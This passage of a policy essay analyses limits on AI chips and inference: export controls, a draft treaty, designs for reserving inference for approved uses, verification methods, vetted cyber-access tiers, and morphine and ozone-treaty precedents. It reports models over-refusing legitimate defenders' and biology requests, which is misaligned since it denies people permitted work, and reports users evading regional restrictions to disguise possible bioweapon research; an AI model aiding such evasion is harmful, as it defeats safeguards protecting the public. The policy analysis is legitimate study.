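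The rule split the European Union, putting ten members in the unrestricted group and 17 in the middle one. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, which had a ceiling on chips while neighbouring Germany had none, also protested. These governments were mainly worried about where companies would build data centres and being treated as second-rank allies. A Polish user could still have used ChatGPT, because the ceiling applied to chips in Poland and the model could run elsewhere.

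Nobody found out how much use the ceilings would have prevented. The Trump administration suspended enforcement in May 2025, and a new rule formally rescinded the old one in November 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

The new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, though it sets no national ceilings. American officials think that buyers there may pass the chips on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States, provided the exporter reports the shipment. An American company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. In response, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports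 and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Export controls on China

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since 2022, mostly to hold back the training of advanced models. The 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip was largely about inference. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the controls, so it has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is larger and faster. Somala's *Ban the H20* points out that the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second than an H100 when serving few users at once.

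He cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. They count as about 150,000 H100-equivalents. That figure greatly understates their value for small batches, but less so for the full batches that big providers run.

Somala argued for a ban expressly to limit China's inference capacity, because reasoning models, agents and automated research all depend on it. He also warned that efficient Chinese software could make up for missing hardware. If China had a fifteenth of the chips but ran models 30 times as efficiently, it could do twice as much inference as the United States. This assumes that American companies would not copy the methods, but DeepSeek has published many of its own.

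In April 2025 the American government began requiring licences for the H20 chip, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, but Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. A similar standoff followed over the faster H200. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Part of China's shortage therefore results from its own government's choices, presumably made to protect Chinese chipmakers.

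Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency in charge of export controls, used to advise that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS (2026) said it wanted the November 2026 rule to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if a foreign data centre will give companies from China, or from other embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this can also apply to chips already installed, if the data centre later takes on such customers.

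The threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 20% of peak speed, these could run V4-Pro for some 30,000 people at once. DeepSeek was already using more than twice as many chips to serve its models in early 2025. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* notes that the rule covers large inference deployments as well as training. It estimates that rented chips abroad provide roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power. If Chinese companies used half of their computing power to serve customers, lost all of the rented chips, and took the whole loss from the customers' half, service would fall by 40%.

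The actual loss will probably be smaller, because BIS may grant licences and the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or videos. Smuggling has also weakened the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese users have lacked inference capacity. In February 2025, after its R1 model suddenly became popular, DeepSeek stopped selling credit to software developers for about three weeks because it was short of server capacity. Export controls made it harder to add chips, but they may not have caused the shortage. Anthropic also rationed its service in 2026, though no export control restricted its supply.

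### Countries outside a treaty

The MIRI draft would use export controls to encourage countries to join. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, and sales to anyone else refused. Members could also keep running the chips they have, so Scher and colleagues treat access to chips as a reward for accepting inspections.

A country that stayed out could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. Its residents could presumably keep using chatbots too. But Scher and colleagues suggest that, if necessary, members could ban non-members from renting chips or connecting to AI models over the internet. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, theirs is the only one that provides for restricting non-members' access to cloud computing.

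In a country with 50 million working-age people and the Global South's average rate of use, a complete ban would cut off 7.7 million users because their government had not signed. They would still have published models and whatever chips were already in the country. A ban on large rentals of computing power has a clear safety purpose, because a government that refuses inspections might use the capacity for AI research. Cutting off ordinary chat would do much less for safety and would mainly put pressure on the government.

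The draft's trade rules also extend beyond AI. Members would need the treaty body's authorisation to sell other advanced chips to non-members. The draft defines these as chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. If a country stayed out for the sake of its AI industry, its whole electronics trade could depend on permits.

Joining would not give a poor country an equal share. The Executive Council could limit worldwide chip production to replacing old chips and a "modest expansion for approved applications". If it did, chips would stay distributed roughly as they were when the treaty began, which amounts to grandfathering. A new member such as Peru could rent capacity but could not easily build a chip industry, because any transfer of manufacturing equipment would require the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues expect the council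 to admit other powerful states besides the United States and China. (Those two would also pay the treaty body's regular budget, and they would give up far more training than anyone else.)

Richer countries have the same complaint about representation. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times notes that the European Commission's president endorsed slowing AI in September 2026 and that eight EU members backed controls on frontier models at the United Nations. It says neither had a visible effect on that month's summit between the American and Chinese presidents.

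### What developing countries have asked for

Developing countries have mostly asked for more access to AI. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping them build their own AI capacity. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 announced plans for a $60 billion AI fund.

On 29 July 2026, China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that focuses on open models and the Global South. According to the Brussels Times piece, China had a commercial motive, since Chinese companies publish many of those models and would gain customers if American companies slowed down.

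Open models address one of these countries' worries, because a foreign company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But running the model takes chips, so a worldwide inference limit would restrict a Kenyan university's use of V4-Pro on its own servers just as it would restrict the use of ChatGPT. A training cap would stop the supply of better open models, so governments that want them have reason to object to both limits.

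### Would cheaper future models have helped poor countries most?

Supporters of further training can argue that a training cap would hurt poor countries most, because they gain most when AI becomes cheap. The price of a given quality of answer has been falling fast, partly because of new models. According to the Brussels Times piece, DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs $5. A user who cannot afford GPT-5.5 may depend entirely on the next cheap model like V4 Flash.

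Language is another reason. Microsoft finds that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. It also attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models getting better at Asian languages. A training cap might have prevented some of that growth. But even the MIRI draft would leave room for such improvements, because it would let a developer train V4-Pro on about 34 billion more tokens without approval. That is almost certainly more than all the text available online in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language.

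Countries A and B can show what the argument depends on. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of the two limits, that new models raise the value of each unit of use by 30% a year unless a training cap stops them, and that the inference limit is now a grandfathered freeze. After two years, the value of AI to each country would be:

| | Training cap | Frozen inference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 × 1.2² = 115 | 80 × 1.3² = 135 |
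| B | 10 × 2² = 40 | 10 × 1.3² = 17 |

A would lose more from the training cap than from frozen inference. B has most of its growth in use still ahead, and which policy would harm it more depends on why its use is doubling. If the cause is that more people are getting phones, electricity and internet connections, the growth would continue under a training cap, and freezing inference would do B more harm. But if B's use is doubling only because new models keep getting cheaper and better at its languages, and it would grow by less than 30% a year without them, B would also lose more from the training cap.

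## Could limited inference be reserved for approved uses?

A government could set aside some scarce inference for purposes it considers important, rather than let price or a queue decide who gets it. Medicine looks like the easiest case, because most medical uses need little computation. If protected users made up 5% of demand and lost nothing, a 30% cut in total supply would reduce everyone else's use by 31.6% (30 ÷ 95), only slightly more than the 30% they would lose if no one were protected. It would be harder to find out who the protected users are, or what their requests are for.

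### Five designs, one hospital and one firm

Suppose a hospital uses 40 million tokens a day. It uses a quarter of them to check diagnoses and treatment plans with a large general-purpose model, much as Penda's clinics do. It uses the rest for discharge letters, staff rotas and insurance claims. The hospital also runs a small specialised model on mammograms.

The firm, also invented, has nine employees who repair old farm machinery. They use agents to translate manuals, trace faults and rewrite the software in machine controllers. The firm runs 20 agent tasks a day at 5 million tokens each, which is more inference than the hospital uses. If a 30% cut raised the price from $1 to $3 per million tokens, as in the earlier example, the firm's daily bill would rise from $100 to $300 and the hospital's from $40 to $120.

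With an approved-use list, the government names the purposes for which inference may be used, such as diagnosis, teaching and scientific research. The hospital's diagnostic work qualifies. A discharge letter probably does too, since it tells the patient which drugs to take. An insurance claim probably does not, although the hospital may be unable to treat people if nobody pays its claims. The firm gets no inference unless somebody thought to list farm machinery repair. It could argue that it supports food production, but an official who accepted that argument would have to accept it from almost every business that supplies farmers.

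Licences for institutions avoid these questions. The government gives the hospital an allowance of 40 million tokens a day, and the hospital decides how to use it, including whether to spend some on rotas. AI companies already run small schemes of this kind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service after a review that includes their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan that research leaders at academic or nonprofit institutions can apply for and then extend to the other members of their laboratories.

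Licensing the hospital would not help a patient at home who asks a chatbot at night whether a chest pain is serious, nor would it help the repair firm. A government could license firms too. The United States has about 35 million small businesses, so if a tenth of them applied and each application took an hour to review, nearly 2,000 full-time reviewers could finish in a year. But the reviewers would have to decide whether tractor repair deserves inference more than wedding planning does, and how much each should get, and every applicant would have a reason to exaggerate its need.

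A government could instead reserve a share of the supply for hospitals, schools and laboratories, and let providers sell the rest to anyone. The firm would then pay $300 a day or somewhat more, without having to justify its use. A reserve larger than its users need would waste computing, because idle chip time can't be stored for later. If the government set aside 10% of the remaining supply for users who made up only 5% of the original demand, everyone else would lose 33.7% of their inference instead of 31.6%, unless providers could sell the unused part each day.

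The hospital in this design pays $1 for tokens that are worth $3 outside, so it could make $80 a day by reselling its whole allowance. Many economists would say the government should instead give the hospital $80 a day and let it compete with the firm, which would require no checks on anyone's tokens. That works as long as providers ration by price. A hospital cannot use the money to get tokens sooner if it is waiting in a queue, or to get them at all if providers have stopped selling in its country.

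An exemption for small models would cover the hospital's mammogram system but not its AI advice on diagnoses. The firm might switch to a small model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. A single H100 running at 20% of its peak speed could then produce the firm's 100 million tokens in about an hour. But the small model might not be able to trace a fault through a thousand pages of manuals.

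Somebody would also have to define "small". V4-Pro is about 14 times as large as gpt-oss-20b by active parameters and about 76 times as large by total parameters. The exemption would weaken the limit, because people can run a small model many times to make up for its lower quality, and none of that computation would count.

The last design forbids listed uses and allows everything else. The hospital and the firm could continue nearly all their ordinary uses without having to justify them. However, a filter against biological weapons might stop a microbiologist from asking how a resistant bacterium spreads, and the firm might have trouble getting an agent to bypass the lock on a tractor's controller, because that resembles hacking. Forbidding a few dangerous uses also frees hardly any computation. Under a binding limit, providers would still have to ration the remaining uses, so they would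 need one of the other designs as well.

### What an inspector can find out

The designs require very different kinds of evidence:

| Design | What an inspector has to establish |
|---|---|
| Approved-use list | The purpose of every request |
| Licences for institutions | Who the institution is, and whether outsiders use its account |
| Reserved share | Who the institution is, and whether it resells cheap tokens |
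| Exemption for small models | The size of the model |
| Forbidden uses | Whether a request falls into one of a few described categories |

A model's size is the easiest thing to check, because inspecting its parameter file once is enough for all users. A user's identity is harder to check, but banks and pharmacies do so every day.

Inspectors may also be able to tell inference from training without reading users' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest putting chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. At 20% of peak speed, 128 H100s running V4-Pro would write about 256,000 tokens, or roughly one megabyte, a second. Groups that wanted to train V4-Pro together would have to exchange a correction for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters. At two bytes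 per correction, sending all 3.2 terabytes over a connection of one megabyte a second would take 37 days, and a training run normally needs thousands of such exchanges.

Slow connections between chips would not prevent all training. Developers keep finding ways to train across distant chips with less communication. The rollouts used in reinforcement learning are inference, so they could still run. A single group of chips could also train a smaller model by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, so 128 would take about three months. Slow connections would therefore need to be combined with other checks.

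In one such check, operators declare what their chips did and inspectors rerun a sample. If 1% of the declarations were false, rerunning 300 at random would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one false declaration (1 − 0.99^300). Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways for states to check declarations and look for undeclared computing, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes. They think states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress. They consider only large operations, with thousands of chips running for months.

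These checks establish only what a computer did. A rerun can confirm that V4-Pro gave a certain answer to a certain question, but not why somebody asked it. For example, a doctor might ask how long a sedative stays in the body before surgery, a patient before driving, an athlete before a drug test, and a novelist before writing a character's death. The four requests use the same number of tokens and the same electricity, and their text may be identical. To learn the purpose, the inspector has to read the rest of the conversation and, if that doesn't help, trust the user.

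Scher and colleagues concede in their notes to the draft that it is "unclear how difficult it would be to monitor AI inference activities". Companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but nobody knows whether they catch them all, or whether the monitoring would stay reliable as models improve. Besides recognising dangerous work, inspectors enforcing an approved-use list would have to recognise beneficial work in every field.

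General-purpose assistants make it harder to separate approved uses from others because people switch purposes without noticing. In one conversation, a hospital pharmacist might check whether two drugs interact, have the advice translated into Somali and draft a complaint to a supplier. An agent that repairs the hospital's appointment system may write code for hours without mentioning a patient. Its work would count as software development if each request were classified separately, but as medicine if requests were classified by institution.

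Users would also have reasons to lie. Under the reserved share, the repair firm would save $200 a day by posing as a clinic. If inspectors checked one account in a thousand each day and recognised every false label, the fine would have to exceed $200,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. If they recognised only half, the fine would have to exceed $400,000. An approved-use list would give firms a stronger reason to lie, because a firm without the right label would get no inference at all.

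Some people already hide what they use AI for. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which users got round its regional restrictions and disguised research that could have supported biological weapons. One researcher reached the Claude models through computers in the United States with an automatically generated account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a single biology request can look legitimate even when it is part of a dangerous project. An approved-use list would give many ordinary people a reason to disguise their requests too, because they would have to make them look useful, not just harmless.

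Reading more conversations would catch more false labels but reduce privacy. Many hospitals and companies require AI providers to delete their data immediately. OpenAI may restrict these customers' access to its more permissive models because it has less information about who is using them and why (Help Net Security, *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, 2026). Anthropic normally keeps data from its most sensitive models for 30 days. It is also preparing software that would check conversations while they stay on computers the customer controls.

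That system could reduce the conflict for a large hospital with its own technical staff. It would help less for the patient with chest pain, whose provider would have to examine the conversation and report, at least in summary, that it was medical. Scher and colleagues say inspectors should see only what they need for verification, but to judge the purpose of a request they need its content, which is the part people most want to keep private.

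### Who may use the hacking functions of Astra and Mythos

AI companies already grant some access based on its intended use, though to prevent harm rather than to save chips. They have gone furthest in cybersecurity, where people use the same skill to find flaws whether they plan to repair or exploit them.

The ordinary version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. An organisation that wants it to refuse fewer of them needs OpenAI's approval for Daybreak Red, the higher tier of its programme for cyber defenders. According to OpenAI, applicants may have to describe their security work and give the company information to judge whether to trust them. Paying for the service does not guarantee approval. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. Individuals can apply only for the lower tier,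 Daybreak Blue, which requires a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key. Even then, Astra keeps its usual restrictions.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Customers in general can use Fable, while Mythos is available only to cyber defenders and life scientists whom the company has vetted. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels:

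| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks with the owner's permission | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the American government | 25 | None |

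An established security firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. So a new firm has to wait, however skilled its staff are. Reviews for Red Team Access were taking more than two weeks because of high demand.

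In tests, the restrictions clearly distinguish between levels of access. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first request when the user had no special access, and 46 of them with Defense Access. With Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives similar figures for requests involving advanced attack techniques. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them and the Daybreak Blue version 2.0%, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in Daybreak Red, answered 95%. The companies ran these tests themselves, and the tests do not measure how often a determined liar gets approved.

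Restricted access can still bring large benefits. Anthropic first gave nearly 50 partners access to Mythos. It then invited about 150 more, including hospitals and water companies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Between April and July 2026, the partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in their own systems.

Restricting inference to approved uses hinders honest people whose work resembles the forbidden kind. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates. Biology was restricted even more heavily at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that Fable 5 was released with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a weaker model. A later change reduced the number of blocked questions by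 about 85% (The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*), which suggests that most of them had been safe enough to answer. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos's hacking abilities to everyone.

### One dangerous function and a million useful ones

A filter for every beneficial use would make far more mistakes than a filter for one well-studied danger. Suppose that providers receive 6 billion requests a day, that 1% of them concern cybersecurity, and that a filter wrongly blocks a tenth of the harmless requests among these. It would wrongly block about 6 million requests a day. Now suppose that half of all requests serve purposes on an approved-use list and that a filter wrongly rejects a tenth of those. It would make 300 million mistakes a day, and the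 other half of all requests would fail because nobody had listed their purpose.

Developers can also describe a dangerous function well enough to test for it. For example, Anthropic could build ten simulated attacks and count how many its filters stopped. But nobody could write a comparable test for every worthwhile use of a chatbot.

If the repair firm invents a new use for its agents, a list of approved uses prohibits it until somebody finds a reason to allow it, whereas a list of forbidden uses permits it by default. Prohibition is a sensible default for hacking a power grid, where one mistake could do enormous harm, but wrongly letting the firm translate a manual would waste only a few tokens.

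Access programmes also stay manageable because few people need the restricted function. A company can check the certificates of several thousand security specialists, but not those of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

### Estimating the need for morphine

Governments have tried before to reserve a restricted good for approved uses. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, countries limit drugs such as morphine to medical and scientific use. Each government estimates how much of each drug it will need in the coming year and sends the estimates to the International Narcotics Control Board, a body of 13 experts. A country may not make and import more of a drug in total than its estimate, apart from amounts for export and stocks. Every international shipment needs an import certificate from the importing country's government and an export authorisation from the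 exporting country's government.

The system has controlled trade well but supplied patients badly. For years, the INCB has found hardly any drugs leaking from legal international trade into the illegal market. But in its annual report for 2014, the INCB noted that countries with 17% of the world's population used 92% of the world's morphine.

The Lancet Commission on palliative care compared supply with need. Knaul, Farmer and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating the access abyss in palliative care and pain relief*, found that the world distributed 298.5 tonnes of opioid medicines a year between 2010 and 2013, measured as morphine. Low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. For each patient who needed palliative care, the yearly supply was:

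| Country | Opioids per patient | Share of need |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.8 mg | 0.2% |
| India | 43 mg | 4% |
| Uganda | 53 mg | 11% |
| Mexico | 562 mg | 36% |
| United States | 55,704 mg | Over 3,000% |

The Commission estimated that closing the gap would cost about $145 million a year if every country could buy at the lowest prices, a tiny share of world health spending. The shortage had little to do with how much morphine the world could produce.

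India offers the clearest evidence that controls on morphine can reduce its medical use. In 1985, its parliament passed a strict drug law with long prison sentences, and many hospitals then needed several licences at once to obtain morphine. Pharmacies and hospitals stopped stocking it because a mistake in the paperwork could end in a criminal charge. *India: Opioid Availability* (Rajagopal and Joranson, 2007) reports that medical use fell by about 97%, to 18 kilograms in 1997, while India was growing opium for the world's drug companies. Parliament reduced the requirement to a single licence in 2014.

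But the Indian law was stricter than the convention required, and under the same convention the United States had far more opioids than its patients needed. The convention also lets a government submit a higher estimate during the year, and the INCB has urged countries with low consumption to do so. When the board surveyed governments in 2014, they named lack of training, fear of addiction and lack of money as obstacles more often than the controls on trade. Legal reform has not been enough in Uganda, which has let specially trained nurses prescribe morphine since 2004 and supplies it free, but still met only about a ninth of the need.

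So the international estimates were probably a smaller cause than national laws, fear and weak health services. But they made it easy for a shortage to continue, because the simplest way to estimate next year's need is from last year's use. A country that uses 4% of what its patients need and raises its estimate by 10% every year would take 34 years to reach the full amount, even if it used everything it ordered. The INCB and the World Health Organization published a guide in 2012 that also explains how to estimate from the number of patients, but this requires health records that the poorest countries often lack.

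A hospital applying for an inference allowance would face the same problem. If it had never used AI to check diagnoses, its usage for the previous year would be zero. Its managers could ask for more, but they might hesitate if an inspector could later accuse them of misusing the surplus, as Indian pharmacists hesitated to stock morphine.

The American figure shows the opposite risk. American doctors decided which patients had an approved need, and companies that profited from sales persuaded them to find that need in far too many patients. Under an approved-use list, AI providers would have a similar interest in helping customers describe their work as medical.

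### Inhalers and strawberry fields

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out substances that damage the ozone layer. Rich countries had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1996, but millions of people with asthma used inhalers that relied on them. In 1992, the member countries had agreed on the conditions for an essential-use exemption:

- the use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society;
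- no acceptable alternative is technically and economically feasible;
- users have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions;
- existing stocks and recycled material cannot supply enough.

A government had to nominate each use, a panel of experts reviewed it, and the member countries set an amount in tonnes. In the late 1990s, inhaler makers in rich countries used roughly 8,000 tonnes of CFCs a year under these exemptions, less than 1% of the world's total use a decade earlier. Meanwhile, manufacturers developed inhalers with other propellants. The United States still had an exemption for 92 tonnes in 2010, and the last exemptions, for China and Russia, ended in the mid-2010s, about twenty years after the arrangement began.

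The exemption for CFC inhalers protected patients, but they could still face higher costs when it ended. After the United States banned the most common CFC inhalers at the end of 2008, the average amount that insured patients with asthma paid per prescription rose from about $14 to $25, and inhaler use fell slightly, according to Jena, Ho and colleagues (2015).

The rules were looser for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Rich countries had to give it up by 2005, except for critical uses. For each exception, a government had to show that losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption", that no feasible alternative existed, and that somebody was working on one. It did not have to show that the use was necessary for health or safety.

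For 2005, the member countries approved about 16,000 tonnes. The United States received about 9,500 tonnes, or 37% of what it had used in 1991. Yearly reviews then reduced the amounts as growers found substitutes. The last American exemptions, for 2016, covered 235 tonnes, nearly all for strawberry fields. A few small exemptions for strawberry plants in Australia and Canada continued into the 2020s.

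A third arrangement is a blanket exemption with no yearly review of amounts, such as the one for methyl bromide used to fumigate internationally traded goods so that pests don't spread. This use stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year while the reviewed uses nearly disappeared. It may have fewer substitutes, but exporters also had less reason to look for them. A permanent exemption for medical AI could have the same effect, protecting a hospital's wasteful uses along with its valuable ones.

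Yearly review best suits large, organised users. Strawberry growers had associations that could collect data on yields and costs for their governments, but nine people who repair tractors would not compile such data every year.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Inference would be harder to track than methyl bromide or morphine. A chemist can distinguish methyl bromide from other gases. Morphine is easy to weigh, and a doctor's prescription ties each dose to a patient. To track inference the same way, officials would need something like a prescription for every conversation.

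The Montreal Protocol's exemptions could also shrink because the world was permanently replacing ozone-depleting substances. Under a lasting inference limit, people would keep wanting more inference, so the reviews might never end.

The biggest difference between AI inference and CFCs is that inference has many more uses. CFCs had a few dozen important uses, and experts knew them all before the phase-out began. Hardly anyone drawing up a list of approved uses for chatbots in early 2023 would have included machine-checked proofs of Erdős problems, or agents that use 5 million tokens on one repair. If officials revised the list once a year, it would always be based on an older version of the technology.

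A list of approved uses would also stop people from discovering which other uses belong on it. Penda had to use AI Consult with thousands of patients before researchers could measure the effect. The tool would probably have failed the criteria for inhalers, since clinics can treat people without it and the trial did not confirm that it improved patients' health. Officials could allow experiments, but then anyone with a new idea could claim to be running one.

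A government could largely protect important uses without judging purposes. It could give everyone a small free allowance, reserve a share for hospitals and similar institutions, let providers sell the rest, and forbid a few dangerous functions for all users. In the earlier example, the cut left about 6 trillion tokens a day. An allowance of 5,000 tokens for each of the 432 million chat users would take 36% of that and would cover a patient who asks about chest pain at night. Institutions that made up 5% of the original demand would take another 7%.

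Because of this protection, the remaining users would lose 43% of the inference they had wanted to use, compared with 30% if everyone shared the cut equally. The repair firm would be among them and would probably pay more than $300 a day, but it would not have to convince anyone that repairing tractors is important.
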